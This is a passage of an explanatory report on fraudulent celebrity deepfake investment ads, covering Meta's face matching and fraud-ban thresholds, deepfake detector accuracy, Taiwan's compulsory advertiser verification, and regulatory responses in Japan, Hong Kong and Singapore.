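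Almost 500,000 public figures had this protection by then, and more than 500,000 by February 2026. Meta enrolled some of them automatically and let them opt out, while those in Britain and the European Union had to opt in. But a local newsreader who is very persuasive to viewers in one city may not be on Meta's list. Meta describes comparing faces, not voices, so this check would have nothing to match in an ad that plays a cloned voice over a picture of a bank building. Cloaking can also defeat it if the celebrity appears only on the landing page, as Richard Branson did in the diabetes scam.

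For news sites, the system's biggest limitation is that it covers only Meta's own platforms. It could block a Martin Lewis deepfake on Facebook while Taboola or Google placed the same video beside a newspaper article. Meta shares blocked web domains with other companies, which may help them find a scam's landing page.

### Detecting that a video is fake

Deepfake detectors look for signs that AI made or altered an image, video or voice. Researchers often measure them by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

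Detectors often score above 90% on laboratory datasets but do worse on real-world material. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 videos from social media. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of about 75% for images and 74% for videos. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a similar test on deepfakes shared in 2024, in which the AUC of open-source detectors fell by about half and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

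Social media platforms compress the files people upload, which can destroy the small flaws a detector relies on. *LITE* (2026) still describes reliable detection under these conditions as an open problem. Detectors may also learn the quirks of a particular test collection instead of general signs of forgery, a concern that *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) investigates.

Newer video generators make fakes harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven of them to produce 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and mixed in 271 real ones. The nine detectors tested had AUCs between 44% and 70%. One detector's AUC fell from 94% on an older collection to 50% on this one. People recognised 53% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes, which is somewhat better than guessing.

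In some ways, this test was harder than checking a typical scam ad. The clips were silent, lasted five seconds and were entirely AI-generated, whereas most of the scam videos Unit 42 studied were altered genuine footage. All nine detectors were also trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, and a company that keeps retraining its detector may do better. Still, the results are a strong reason not to let an ad run just because a detector found nothing wrong with it.

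### Fake video, real fraud

Even a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't show whether an ad is fraudulent. If an actor let a bank use AI to dub an ad into French, that ad would be synthetic but not fraudulent. AI is also an ordinary part of making ads now. When Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, placed test ads on Facebook that promised a 10% return every week, Meta's system offered to improve them with AI. A rule that blocked every synthetic ad would therefore block many legitimate ones.

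An ad can also be fraudulent without being AI-generated. FizzCore's early celebrity pictures were photoshopped, and a scammer could put a real photograph of Carney above an invented quotation. A deepfake detector might correctly classify that photograph as genuine. Lin and colleagues warn that labels on AI content could likewise make people trust misleading material that is unlabelled.

To identify a fraudulent endorsement, a platform has to find out whether the celebrity agreed to it and whether the product is what the ad claims. It can't determine either from the video alone. It could ask the celebrity's representatives or check for a financial licence, without needing to know how the advertiser made the video.

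Detection also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue that researchers should measure whether a harmful action was prevented as well as whether software recognised the fake. They focus mainly on deepfake calls, but the same applies to ads. If Facebook identifies a Carney deepfake after someone has given a call centre their phone number, removing the ad won't stop the calls.

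### How certain Meta had to be

Platforms also have to decide how to treat advertisers they suspect of fraud but aren't sure about. Horwitz (2025) reported in November that, according to internal documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the estimate was lower but fraud was still likely, Meta charged the advertiser more to win ad auctions.

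Meta called these higher prices "penalty bids". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests had shown a fall in scam reports and a slight fall in revenue. The policy probably deters scammers with thin margins, but investment scammers can usually afford the higher price, and Meta earns more from every scam ad that still wins.

In late 2024, according to the documents, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and it expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was barred in the first half of 2025 from taking action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

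Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share of revenue was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a new figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

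Sometimes the problem was Meta's rules rather than its ability to detect the ads. In April 2025, the month of the Canadian election, staff found $250,000 worth of crypto scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. An internal document read, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

Meta's experience in China suggests that more enforcement can work. Horwitz and a colleague reported that a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and began admitting new Chinese ad agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share had returned to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Other things may have changed over that period, but the limits of detection alone don't easily explain the fall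 and rise.

### What a lower threshold would do

A small example helps to show what is at stake in choosing a threshold. Suppose a platform has 100,000 advertisers, of whom 2,000 are scammers, and its software sorts them as follows:

- 500 advertisers with a 98% chance of being scammers, of whom 490 are.
- 1,000 with an 80% chance, of whom 800 are.
- 1,000 with a 40% chance, of whom 400 are.
- 97,500 with a chance of about 0.3%, of whom 310 are.

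| Ban advertisers at or above | Scammers banned | Scammers missed | Honest advertisers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 | 1,510 | 10 |
| 75% | 1,290 | 710 | 210 |
| 35% | 1,690 | 310 | 810 |

In an invented example, lowering the threshold for banning advertisers from 95% to 75% stops another 800 scammers but bans another 200 honest businesses. Lowering it further to 35% stops 400 more scammers but bans 600 more honest businesses. Any imperfect system faces this kind of trade-off when its threshold changes, whereas better software reduces both kinds of mistake.

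The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If *C* is the cost of banning an honest advertiser and *H* is the harm from leaving a scammer alone, a ban does more good than harm when the probability of fraud is above:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

For this to equal 95%, *C* has to be 19 times *H*, so Meta's threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 scammers continue. That seems very hard to justify if *H* includes the victims' losses, since a single victim can lose thousands of dollars. It is easier to understand if the platform counts only its own losses, because the victims bear most of the harm and the scammer is a paying customer.

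The platform could also pause an account until the owner proves who they are, which harms honest advertisers less than a ban. If delaying an honest business does a ninth of the harm a scammer would do, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. The platform could then pause and check everyone in the first three groups of the example, and let the honest ones continue.

Fraudulent ads make up a small share of a news site's many impressions, so even an accurate filter will raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues illustrate this problem with a system that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. In early 2025, Confiant found that one in 313 ad impressions was a security violation. At those rates, a filter screening 100,000 impressions would block about 288 bad ads and 997 legitimate ones, so more than three-quarters of the ads it blocked would be harmless. But at, say,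 $5 per thousand impressions, those 997 ads would have earned only about $5, and the publisher could often sell the space to the next bidder.

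## Taiwan: compulsory advertiser verification and where the ads went

Since January 1, 2025, Taiwan has required its largest advertising platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, a check that doesn't depend on software recognising a suspicious ad. The Taiwanese government reports that investment scam ads have fallen by 96%. Meta's internal documents also indicate that verification helps, but give a much lower estimate of its immediate effect. According to the documents, Meta's system showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

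### From financial advertisers to everyone

Taiwan began with investment ads. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scams, it passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. By May 2024, platforms also had to remove a suspected investment scam ad within 24 hours of hearing from the police, or pay NT$120,000 (under US$4,000) for each breach. *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, by Chung and Chung, describes the targets as fake ads using famous people's names. One such ad on Facebook used a picture of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

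Meta asked the regulators for more time to comply with the 2023 rules and got it, but still didn't satisfy them. The regulators responded with a much broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which took effect on July 31, 2024. It covers all advertisers, so platforms no longer have to work out which ads are financial. Having to make that distinction weakens Google's licence check in Britain.

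The official gazette, in 總統府公報's *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例* (2024), contains the full text. These are the main duties and fines (NT$1 million was about US$33,000 in May 2025):

| What the platform must do | Ordinary fine | Fine for a serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who placed each ad and who paid for it | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million |
| Label each ad, name the advertiser and funder, and disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million |
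| Remove a scam ad by the deadline after an official notice | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million |
| Suspend an account that the police identify as fraudulent | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million |

Detailed rules followed on November 30, 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) set the removal deadline at 24 hours, this time for every kind of scam ad. Its rules on identity checks, in *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, let an advertiser send a copy of an identity document and confirm it in one of several ways, from a live video call with random questions to a one-time password. The password is a much weaker check because it may prove only that the applicant controls a phone number.

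The disclosure rule applies to synthetic endorsements. A scammer is unlikely to label a video as a deepfake, but the missing label is itself a breach, so the ministry can fine the platform without proving that the product is a fraud.

The Act also lets victims claim against a platform that knew about a scam ad and failed to act as the law requires. The platform shares liability with the advertiser for the losses of people who believed the ad. The Act also protects platforms from claims for damage caused by carrying out their anti-fraud duties, which makes it less risky for them to suspend an advertiser who might turn out to be honest.

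The threat of fines persuaded Meta to comply. According to its staff, regulators had warned of a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, close to the ordinary maximum in the Act. Staff calculated that the total would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and concluded that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled that $342 million.

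### Whether the law reaches news sites

The Act binds only the platforms listed by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry's *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準* sets two criteria for listing: the risk that fraudsters will advertise on the platform, and monthly visitors from Taiwan exceeding 5% of the population. In September 2024 the ministry listed six platforms belonging to four companies: Google and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, the messaging app LINE, and TikTok. It added Threads, Meta's text-based social network, from September 15, 2025, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The list includes no news site.

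A news site could qualify, however. The Act defines an online advertising platform as a business that is paid to run ads on a platform or in an ad space, and is the last online platform in the chain, where the public sees the ad. For a Taboola ad on a newspaper's page, that seems to mean the newspaper. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the threshold is roughly 1.15 million visitors a month. Taiwan's biggest news sites probably pass it. The ministry would also have to find that the risk of fraud is high enough, which it judges partly from official statistics on illegal investment ads and reports from the public.

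This definition puts the duty on the company that usually knows least about the advertiser. Taboola has the advertiser's account, but the law appears to place no duty on it because it isn't the last platform. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, explains that a platform must disclose the required information even when an ad arrives through an advertising network, and must check that such ads comply. A designated newspaper would therefore probably need a contract requiring Taboola to provide the advertiser's identity.

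The law probably doesn't cover ads that Google places on other companies' sites. Google is a designated company, but the platforms the ministry names are Google and YouTube, and the last platform for a Google ad on a newspaper's page is the newspaper. There is some doubt, because the Act requires an operator to verify advertisers for "its online advertising service", and Google's service includes selling space on other sites.

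Under its own policy, Google has since 2022 let only businesses authorised by Taiwan's regulators advertise financial services there, according to an August 2024 statement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The policy may keep some investment scams off news sites, but Google can change it without asking the government. Google's equivalent checks in Britain and Australia also exempted DV360, the buying platform FizzCore used in Germany.

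### Small fines so far

The ministry issued its first penalties in May 2025, fining Meta NT$500,000 for each of two Facebook ads that failed to disclose who had placed and paid for them, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In August 2025, after complaints from Taipei's city government, it fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for missing the 24-hour removal deadline, according to TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay* (2025).

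Taiwan told Reuters that it fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The May and August fines account for only about $115,000 of that, so at least one other fine must have been much larger. The total was less than 0.2% of the $342 million a year that Meta had been earning from ads that broke its rules.

三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reports that the ministry fined Meta twice more on a single day in August 2026, NT$5 million each time. One fine concerned the disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake images of people, and the other concerned Meta's handling of scam ads. Meta said it had dealt with over 99% of cases within the time limit.

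In September 2026, opposition legislators complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case and called on the ministry to use the NT$100 million maximum, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The Act's minimum fine for these breaches is NT$200,000, so the figure can't be the average of fines actually imposed. The legislators probably also counted cases that led to no fine.

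Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that, in the early months of enforcement, police referred 15 cases to the ministry and only two resulted in fines. The minister at the time said platforms usually complied with removal requests and the identity rules. Meta had rushed to verify advertisers because it expected a fine for every unverified scam ad, and that threat may become less convincing if the ministry keeps fining so few.

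### Down 96% or down 29%

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the previous year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's tests in the places that made verification compulsory, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29%. The ministry and Meta measured different things, so both could be right.

Meta's tests measured the effect of verification when it began, while the ministry's figures cover about a year, which gave Meta time to catch scammers who had passed the first check. The ministry's figures also cover two kinds of scam ad that the government was trying especially hard to stop, but Meta's figure is for scam ads in general. The 29% figure is the highest result from tests in more than one place, so the fall in Taiwan may have been smaller.

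The biggest difference is probably the number of measures. Alongside verification, Taiwan had the 24-hour removal deadline and its own AI system for scanning ads on Meta's platforms. Digital Watch credits the Ministry of Digital Affairs' AI with detecting and removing about 100,000 scam ads in 2025. The government also opened a reporting portal, which the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* describes as open to the public, central agencies and local governments. Meta was introducing facial recognition for celebrities in the same period.

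Suppose Taiwan had 100 investment scam ads before the change and verification immediately removed 29, leaving 71. A 96% fall means that only four remained after a year, so the other measures, together with any slower effects of verification, would have to have removed 67 of the 71, or 94%. That's possible, but it makes the ministry's figure a poor guide to what another country could achieve with verification alone.

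The 96% figure may also overstate the improvement. The ministry has not explained how it counted the ads, and its scanner covers Meta's platforms. If some scammers moved to native recommendation ads on Taiwanese news sites, a count based on that scanner would fall even though they were still advertising.

Meta's own removals have risen. It said it had removed 7.8 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and December 2025, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!*, whose headline mistranslates the number. By mid-July 2026 the total was 10.9 million, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The monthly average rose from about 355,000 in the first period to about 475,000 in the second. The public could still be seeing fewer scam ads if Meta is catching more of them before they run. But the increase suggests that scammers are still trying hard to advertise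 in Taiwan, despite having to verify their identity.

Meta also disabled more than 40,000 advertising accounts in Taiwan in the first six and a half months of 2026. It hasn't said how many had passed verification. Some scammers could pass verification under their own names. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) describes an advertising company in Tainan that published large numbers of ads impersonating investment experts. Meta disabled its accounts and passed information to the government, and prosecutors broke up the group. An identity check might not have stopped a real local company from advertising, but it would have given police a way to find the company.

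TikTok reported that over six months it removed 45,063 scam ads in Taiwan after reports from the authorities, and acted against 784 advertisers. Google, whose systems also place ads on news sites, gave the ministry only worldwide figures. The official results therefore do not include the number of scam ads on Taiwanese news sites, or even the number Google removed in Taiwan.

### What verifying everyone would cost

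According to Meta's documents, the company could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Some of that loss would come from honest businesses that never complete the check, but the published estimate doesn't separate them from scammers.

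Meta had good evidence that unverified advertisers were a problem. A 2022 analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. Verification has limits, though, since advertisers who identified themselves still produced a good deal of problematic advertising.

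In late 2024 Meta considered verifying all advertisers voluntarily. A strategy document argued that this would let the company choose its own timetable and definition of verification. Staff planned to announce the decision in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement, and cancelled it after leadership changed its mind. Meta kept what the documents call a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where the law required it.

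Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said verification works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools" and that advertisers Meta considers verified now provide 70% of its revenue, up from 55% in 2024, according to the documents. A verification vendor that also works with Google had quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the vendor down because its process took too long.

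### Showing the blocked ads elsewhere

An advertiser on Facebook can run one campaign in several countries. If only Taiwan requires verification, Meta's system can leave out Taiwan and spend a scammer's money in the other countries without the scammer doing anything.

Meta found in tests that ads blocked in Taiwan were being shown in other countries instead. A document from March 2025 said that revenue from the blocked ads was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the same would apply to harm. Another analysis warned that scammers who needed verification in only one country would shift their harm to others. Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another. They also warned that countries receiving more of the ads might then introduce tougher rules.

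Reuters reporter Horwitz placed test ads promising a 10% weekly return. Resellers gave him access to accounts linked to Meta's large Chinese agency partners, which have special protection from automatic removal. Even with these accounts, he couldn't advertise in Taiwan or Singapore without verification. But more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw the ads, and over three dozen sent him inquiries. The test shows how easily an unverified advertiser can reach other countries, but not how many of those impressions would otherwise have gone to Taiwan.

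The overall benefit of a national rule is therefore:

net effect = fall in the regulated country − rise in other countries

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers buy a million impressions a month in Taiwan at $10 per thousand. If verification blocks 29% of them, the scammers lose 290,000 impressions and have $2,900 unspent. The net effect depends on what they do with that money.

| What happens to the $2,900 | Rise in other countries | Net fall in scam impressions |
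|---|---|---|
| The scammers keep it | 0 | 290,000 |
| Half buys ads elsewhere at $10 per thousand | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| All of it buys ads elsewhere at $10 per thousand | 290,000 | 0 |
| All of it buys ads elsewhere at $5 per thousand | 580,000 | −290,000 |

In the last row, total scam impressions rise worldwide because ads are cheaper in the other countries. This is a realistic concern, since Meta's tools gave Horwitz lower price estimates for engagement in India and Brazil. But more impressions don't necessarily mean bigger losses. If people in the cheaper countries lose half as much per impression, total losses stay the same.

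Reuters reports that Meta recouped "much" of the lost revenue through other markets but gives no percentage, so the real figure can't be put into the formula. The amount probably varies between campaigns. A generic crypto ad can run almost anywhere, but a fake Chinese-language endorsement by a Taiwanese financial commentator is of little use in Brazil. If a campaign is aimed only at Taiwan, Meta's system can't show its ads in another country instead. To move such a campaign, the scammer has to make a new version with a different celebrity, though AI has made this much cheaper.

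Stone pointed to a 50% drop in user reports of scams over the previous year. This suggests that Meta's other measures may have reduced scams overall, but it is weak evidence that ads did not move from Taiwan to other places. Taiwan's $342 million in rule-breaking ads was only about 2% of the $16 billion that Meta had projected worldwide for scams and banned goods. Even if all of those ads had moved, the change would be hard to see in global figures.

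### New methods inside Taiwan

Some scammers seem to have stayed in Taiwan but stopped using ads. In December 2025 Meta warned that they were turning to private messages in which they pretended to be someone the victim knew. Scams that used ordinary social media posts and single-page online shops then surged. King of Computer Media reports that these cases rose 56% and losses from them rose 733%, even as total fraud losses fell. It doesn't give the comparison period or the starting level, so the large percentages may partly reflect a small starting level.

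The timing fits the theory that blocking ads pushed scammers into other methods, but the criminals behind a fake shop selling cheap fruit may not be the ones behind a fake Jensen Huang investment. Meta's services still featured in 84% of the fraud cases in interior ministry figures for the first four months of 2026.

Advertiser verification can't stop unpaid posts, which have no advertiser to verify. The authorities can order a listed platform to take a post down, but only after they learn about it. Between June and late August 2026, Meta suspended more than 7,900 Threads users over posts offering cheap farm produce, fan merchandise and similar goods.

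## Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore: requests, a voluntary charter and orders

In 2024, investment ads with fake celebrity endorsements were flooding Facebook and Instagram in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would soon make it verify every advertiser, as Taiwan was about to. Japan sent the platforms requests instead. Hong Kong's financial regulators agreed on a voluntary charter with the platforms, while Singapore issued Meta orders backed by criminal penalties.

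### Japan's requests

Japan's communications ministry wrote to Meta on June 21, 2024, and to other large social networks through an industry body, asking them to screen advertisers more strictly and remove ads that impersonate people. 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026) reports that the ministry began monitoring eight companies in November 2025 by sending them questions, and that a panel of experts then assessed the answers. Companies face no penalty for not answering.

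Many of the answers were vague. Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE Yahoo, which runs the LINE messaging app and the Yahoo! JAPAN portal, said they verified advertisers according to risk. They didn't adequately explain which risks they meant, or whether a check involved identity documents or just a phone number. LINE Yahoo reported how many removal requests it received and how many ads it removed, but the panel's assessment, published in July 2026, found that Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given adequate figures.

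Google and LINE Yahoo said that if only the content of an approved ad's landing page changes, they recheck the ad when necessary. Meta and TikTok said they recheck an ad if the ad or its link changes, so a scammer could still swap the page at the same link after approval.

On August 7, 2026, seven Japanese ministries and agencies sent a joint request to Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X. They asked for reliable identity checks, including electronic ones, and for ads to show who the advertiser is and whether the ad is mainly AI-generated. They also asked the companies to report by March 16, 2027, on what they did between October and February, including how many advertisers they turned away and how long removals took. According to its text, the request is administrative guidance and not a binding order. When a reporter asked in November whether the monitoring was reducing harm, the communications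 minister, Hisayuki Fujii, replied that the ministry would keep encouraging voluntary improvement.

In 2025, police recorded 3,785 cases of social media investment fraud that began with an ad. YouTube accounted for 1,024 of them, up from 49 the year before, even though most of the ads people see on Google's services come from verified advertisers. In the first half of 2026, YouTube accounted for 347 cases and Instagram for 567, nearly as many as Instagram's 617 for all of 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026).

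At a hearing in November 2026, the ministry warned that stricter controls at one company might just move the harm to another. It also said that some ads now feature invented investors instead of real celebrities. Face matching can't catch these ads because they don't impersonate anyone. Others only invite people to a free study group, and the ministry acknowledged that it may be impossible to tell from the outside whether such an ad is illegal.

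### Cleaning up the searches regulators used

Japanese officials checked on Meta by searching its ad library for scams. According to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management, Meta's staff realised this and described the searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was doing. The staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

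By the end, staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Takayuki Kobayashi, told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not require verification. The documents don't show that the clean-up caused that decision, but Meta considered the tactic successful enough to add it to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries, including the United States, India and Australia.

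Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Nobody seems to dispute that Meta removed the ads, and people in Japan were better off without them. But the documents also describe the aim as making problematic ads "not findable" by regulators, investigators and journalists, and refer to managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

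Stone's argument works only if the ads that turn up in searches are typical of the rest. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads, and 400 of them contain the names and phrases that regulators search for. If staff delete those 400, regulators will find none, even though the total has fallen by only 4%. The number of times people see scam ads could fall by more or less than 4%, since some ads reach far more people than others, and the library has no impression counts for most of them.

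Meta also changed the library's searches to show only active ads by default. Ads that Meta has already blocked no longer appear, so the count falls even if scammers are advertising as much as before. Its systems now recheck every ad that appears in a new search, but ads that nobody searches for don't get this extra check. The library is therefore harder to use as a test, even for a regulator that keeps its search terms secret, because each search can lead Meta to remove scam ads from the results.

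A regulator could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of people to record the ads they see. The police figures are also more useful than the searches because they count people who lost money, but they depend on victims reporting the crime and remembering how it began. The Instagram figures for 2026 suggest that any improvement from the clean-up didn't last.

### The lawsuits against Meta

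Yusaku Maezawa, the founder of a large online clothing retailer, sued Meta in May 2024 over ads that used his face, seeking one yen in damages and an order to stop them. La Télé's *Un milliardaire japonais débouté dans sa plainte contre Meta pour fraude* (2026) describes a typical ad, in which Maezawa seemed to say he had started with 10,000 yen and now made 1.3 million yen in four days. He meant the one-yen claim to establish whether Meta was acting illegally. A ruling that it was would have made it easier for victims to seek compensation.

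The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case on November 10, 2026. *Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads* (2026) reports that the court found the ads had infringed Maezawa's publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a celebrity's name and image. But the court held that Meta only provided the platform and wasn't directly involved in the posts.

The court did not rule out holding a platform liable for leaving such ads up. According to 弁護士ドットコムニュース's *前澤友作さん、メタ社への1円訴訟で敗訴…フェイスブック詐欺広告のパブリシティ権侵害は認定*, the result depended partly on how much Meta knew. Maezawa had sent Meta a notice before the ads ran, but it didn't identify their content or location, and the court saw no evidence that Meta could have recognised them immediately. This standard is difficult for a celebrity to meet, because an ad's location can't be given before it runs and the ad may be hard to find afterwards.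 Ben Fogle's lawyers, for example, couldn't find the ads that used his face.

The court also refused to order Meta to stop the ads, partly because Meta had taken down about a tenth of them after one day and nearly all within two. Maezawa objected that many people would see the ads and lose money in that time (J-CAST ニュース, *前澤友作氏「2日以内に消せばいいではさすがに無理」 詐欺広告めぐるメタ訴訟、実損への賠償責任を主張*, 2026). Some scam ads in Canada and Germany ran for only a few hours, which supports his objection. Maezawa's lawyers were considering an appeal, and Meta welcomed the ruling (Li, *肖像遭詐騙廣告濫用，日本富豪前澤友作提告Meta卻敗訴*, 2026).

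Victims had already lost a similar case in Yokohama on October 15. Six people and a company had asked for about 43 million yen over ads they saw between April and November 2023. They argued that Meta knew fake ads were rampant and could easily have removed them. The court found it hard to conclude that Meta could easily have recognised these ads as fake when they were published, and said Meta wasn't necessarily obliged to check whether ads were true. This was the first ruling in a series of similar suits before six district courts, and the plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026).

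Both cases involved ads from 2023 or early 2024. It may be easier to show what a platform knew about newer ads. In August 2026 the communications ministry and Japan's Internet Hotline Center, which asks platforms to remove illegal content, revised their guidelines to list ads that, without permission, use a celebrity's name to show false investment results. Maezawa's notice did not identify a particular ad, but a removal request from the hotline would.

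### Hong Kong's charter

Hong Kong's regulators had considered stricter measures against financial scams, but in July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have required financial advertisers to be verified. According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta's staff helped the regulators draft a voluntary charter and coordinated with Google to present a "united front". The lobbyist credited "skillful negotiations" and said the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

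Google said it signed voluntarily, after dealing directly with the regulators, because it believed the charter would benefit customers. The regulators would not answer questions about Meta. They said verification was one of many ways to protect investors, and that they had no power to impose it themselves.

If so, the lobbyist may have exaggerated what Meta had prevented, since the regulators could not have required verification without help from another part of the government. The stricter rules may have been an earlier draft of the charter.

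The lobbyist's description of the final wording is easier to check. In the *Anti-Scam Consumer Protection Charter 3.0* (2025), published by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and three other regulators, companies say they will "adopt a risk-based approach to facilitate verification", using necessary and proportionate measures. A company that already verifies some advertisers could sign this without changing anything. The charter's commitments are also "voluntary and non-legally binding".

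The charter commits the companies to checking advertisers' identities, but not to stronger checks than they already had. Ma reported a firmer commitment in the *South China Morning Post*, writing that the companies had pledged to strengthen these checks.

On July 30, 2025, legislator Chan Chun-ying asked the government what targets it had set and how it would ensure companies kept their promises. In his reply, published as the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*, treasury secretary Christopher Hui listed what companies would do but gave no numerical target, and said regulators would "maintain communication" with them. Hui also pointed to a fall in phishing scams after two earlier charters. Those charters were mainly promises by banks and shops, such as not texting customers links that ask for card details, so the fall is weak evidence that a charter can reduce scam ads.

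### Singapore's orders

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in July 2023, allows an authority within the police to order an online service to adopt specific measures. The authority first used this power against Meta on September 24, 2025. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) reports that police had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook ads and accounts impersonating senior officials in the year to June 2025. The order gave Meta until September 30 to protect those officials with enhanced facial recognition and prioritize reports from users in Singapore. Meta already had a face-matching system, so the order mostly affected whom the system protected in Singapore and how quickly Meta handled reports.

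If Meta disobeys without a reasonable excuse, a court can fine it up to S$1 million (about US$775,000, according to TechNadu's *Singapore Orders Meta to Implement Facebook Anti-Scam Measures*), plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues to disobey after conviction. Meta took in US$775,000 in revenue every two and a half minutes on average in 2024, so a criminal conviction might worry the company more than the fine.

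Police then saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the officials named in the order, but scammers switched to impersonating other people. Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) gives no figures for either change. It does announce a second order, issued on January 27, 2026, which extended the protection in stages:

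- to other government office holders by January 31
- to people whom police considered at high risk of impersonation by February 28
- to notable Facebook users in Singapore by June 30

The switch suggests that face matching worked for the people on the list, since scammers otherwise had little reason to abandon their faces. It also shows the weakness of protecting only those on a list. The high-risk group includes anyone whose impersonation has led to a police report, so some people will get protection only after scammers have used their faces. In October 2026, more than three months after the last deadline, police were still warning about Facebook ads that impersonated well-known investors.

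The Singapore Police Force (2026) reports that sharing information with Meta led the company to act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked "entities, pages and accounts" in 2026. That total covers far more than impersonation, so it isn't comparable to the 2,000 ads and accounts that prompted the first order.

Singapore has since moved closer to Taiwan's approach. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have until January 31, 2027, to verify advertisers against government-issued records and block financial firms that aren't licensed in Singapore. They must also check ads for links that hide their real destination. Meta already required some verification in Singapore in 2025, when Horwitz's test ads couldn't run there without it. The new code sets a standard for that verification and would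 apply to ads with invented investors as well as famous ones.

### What each government could enforce

| | Japan | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
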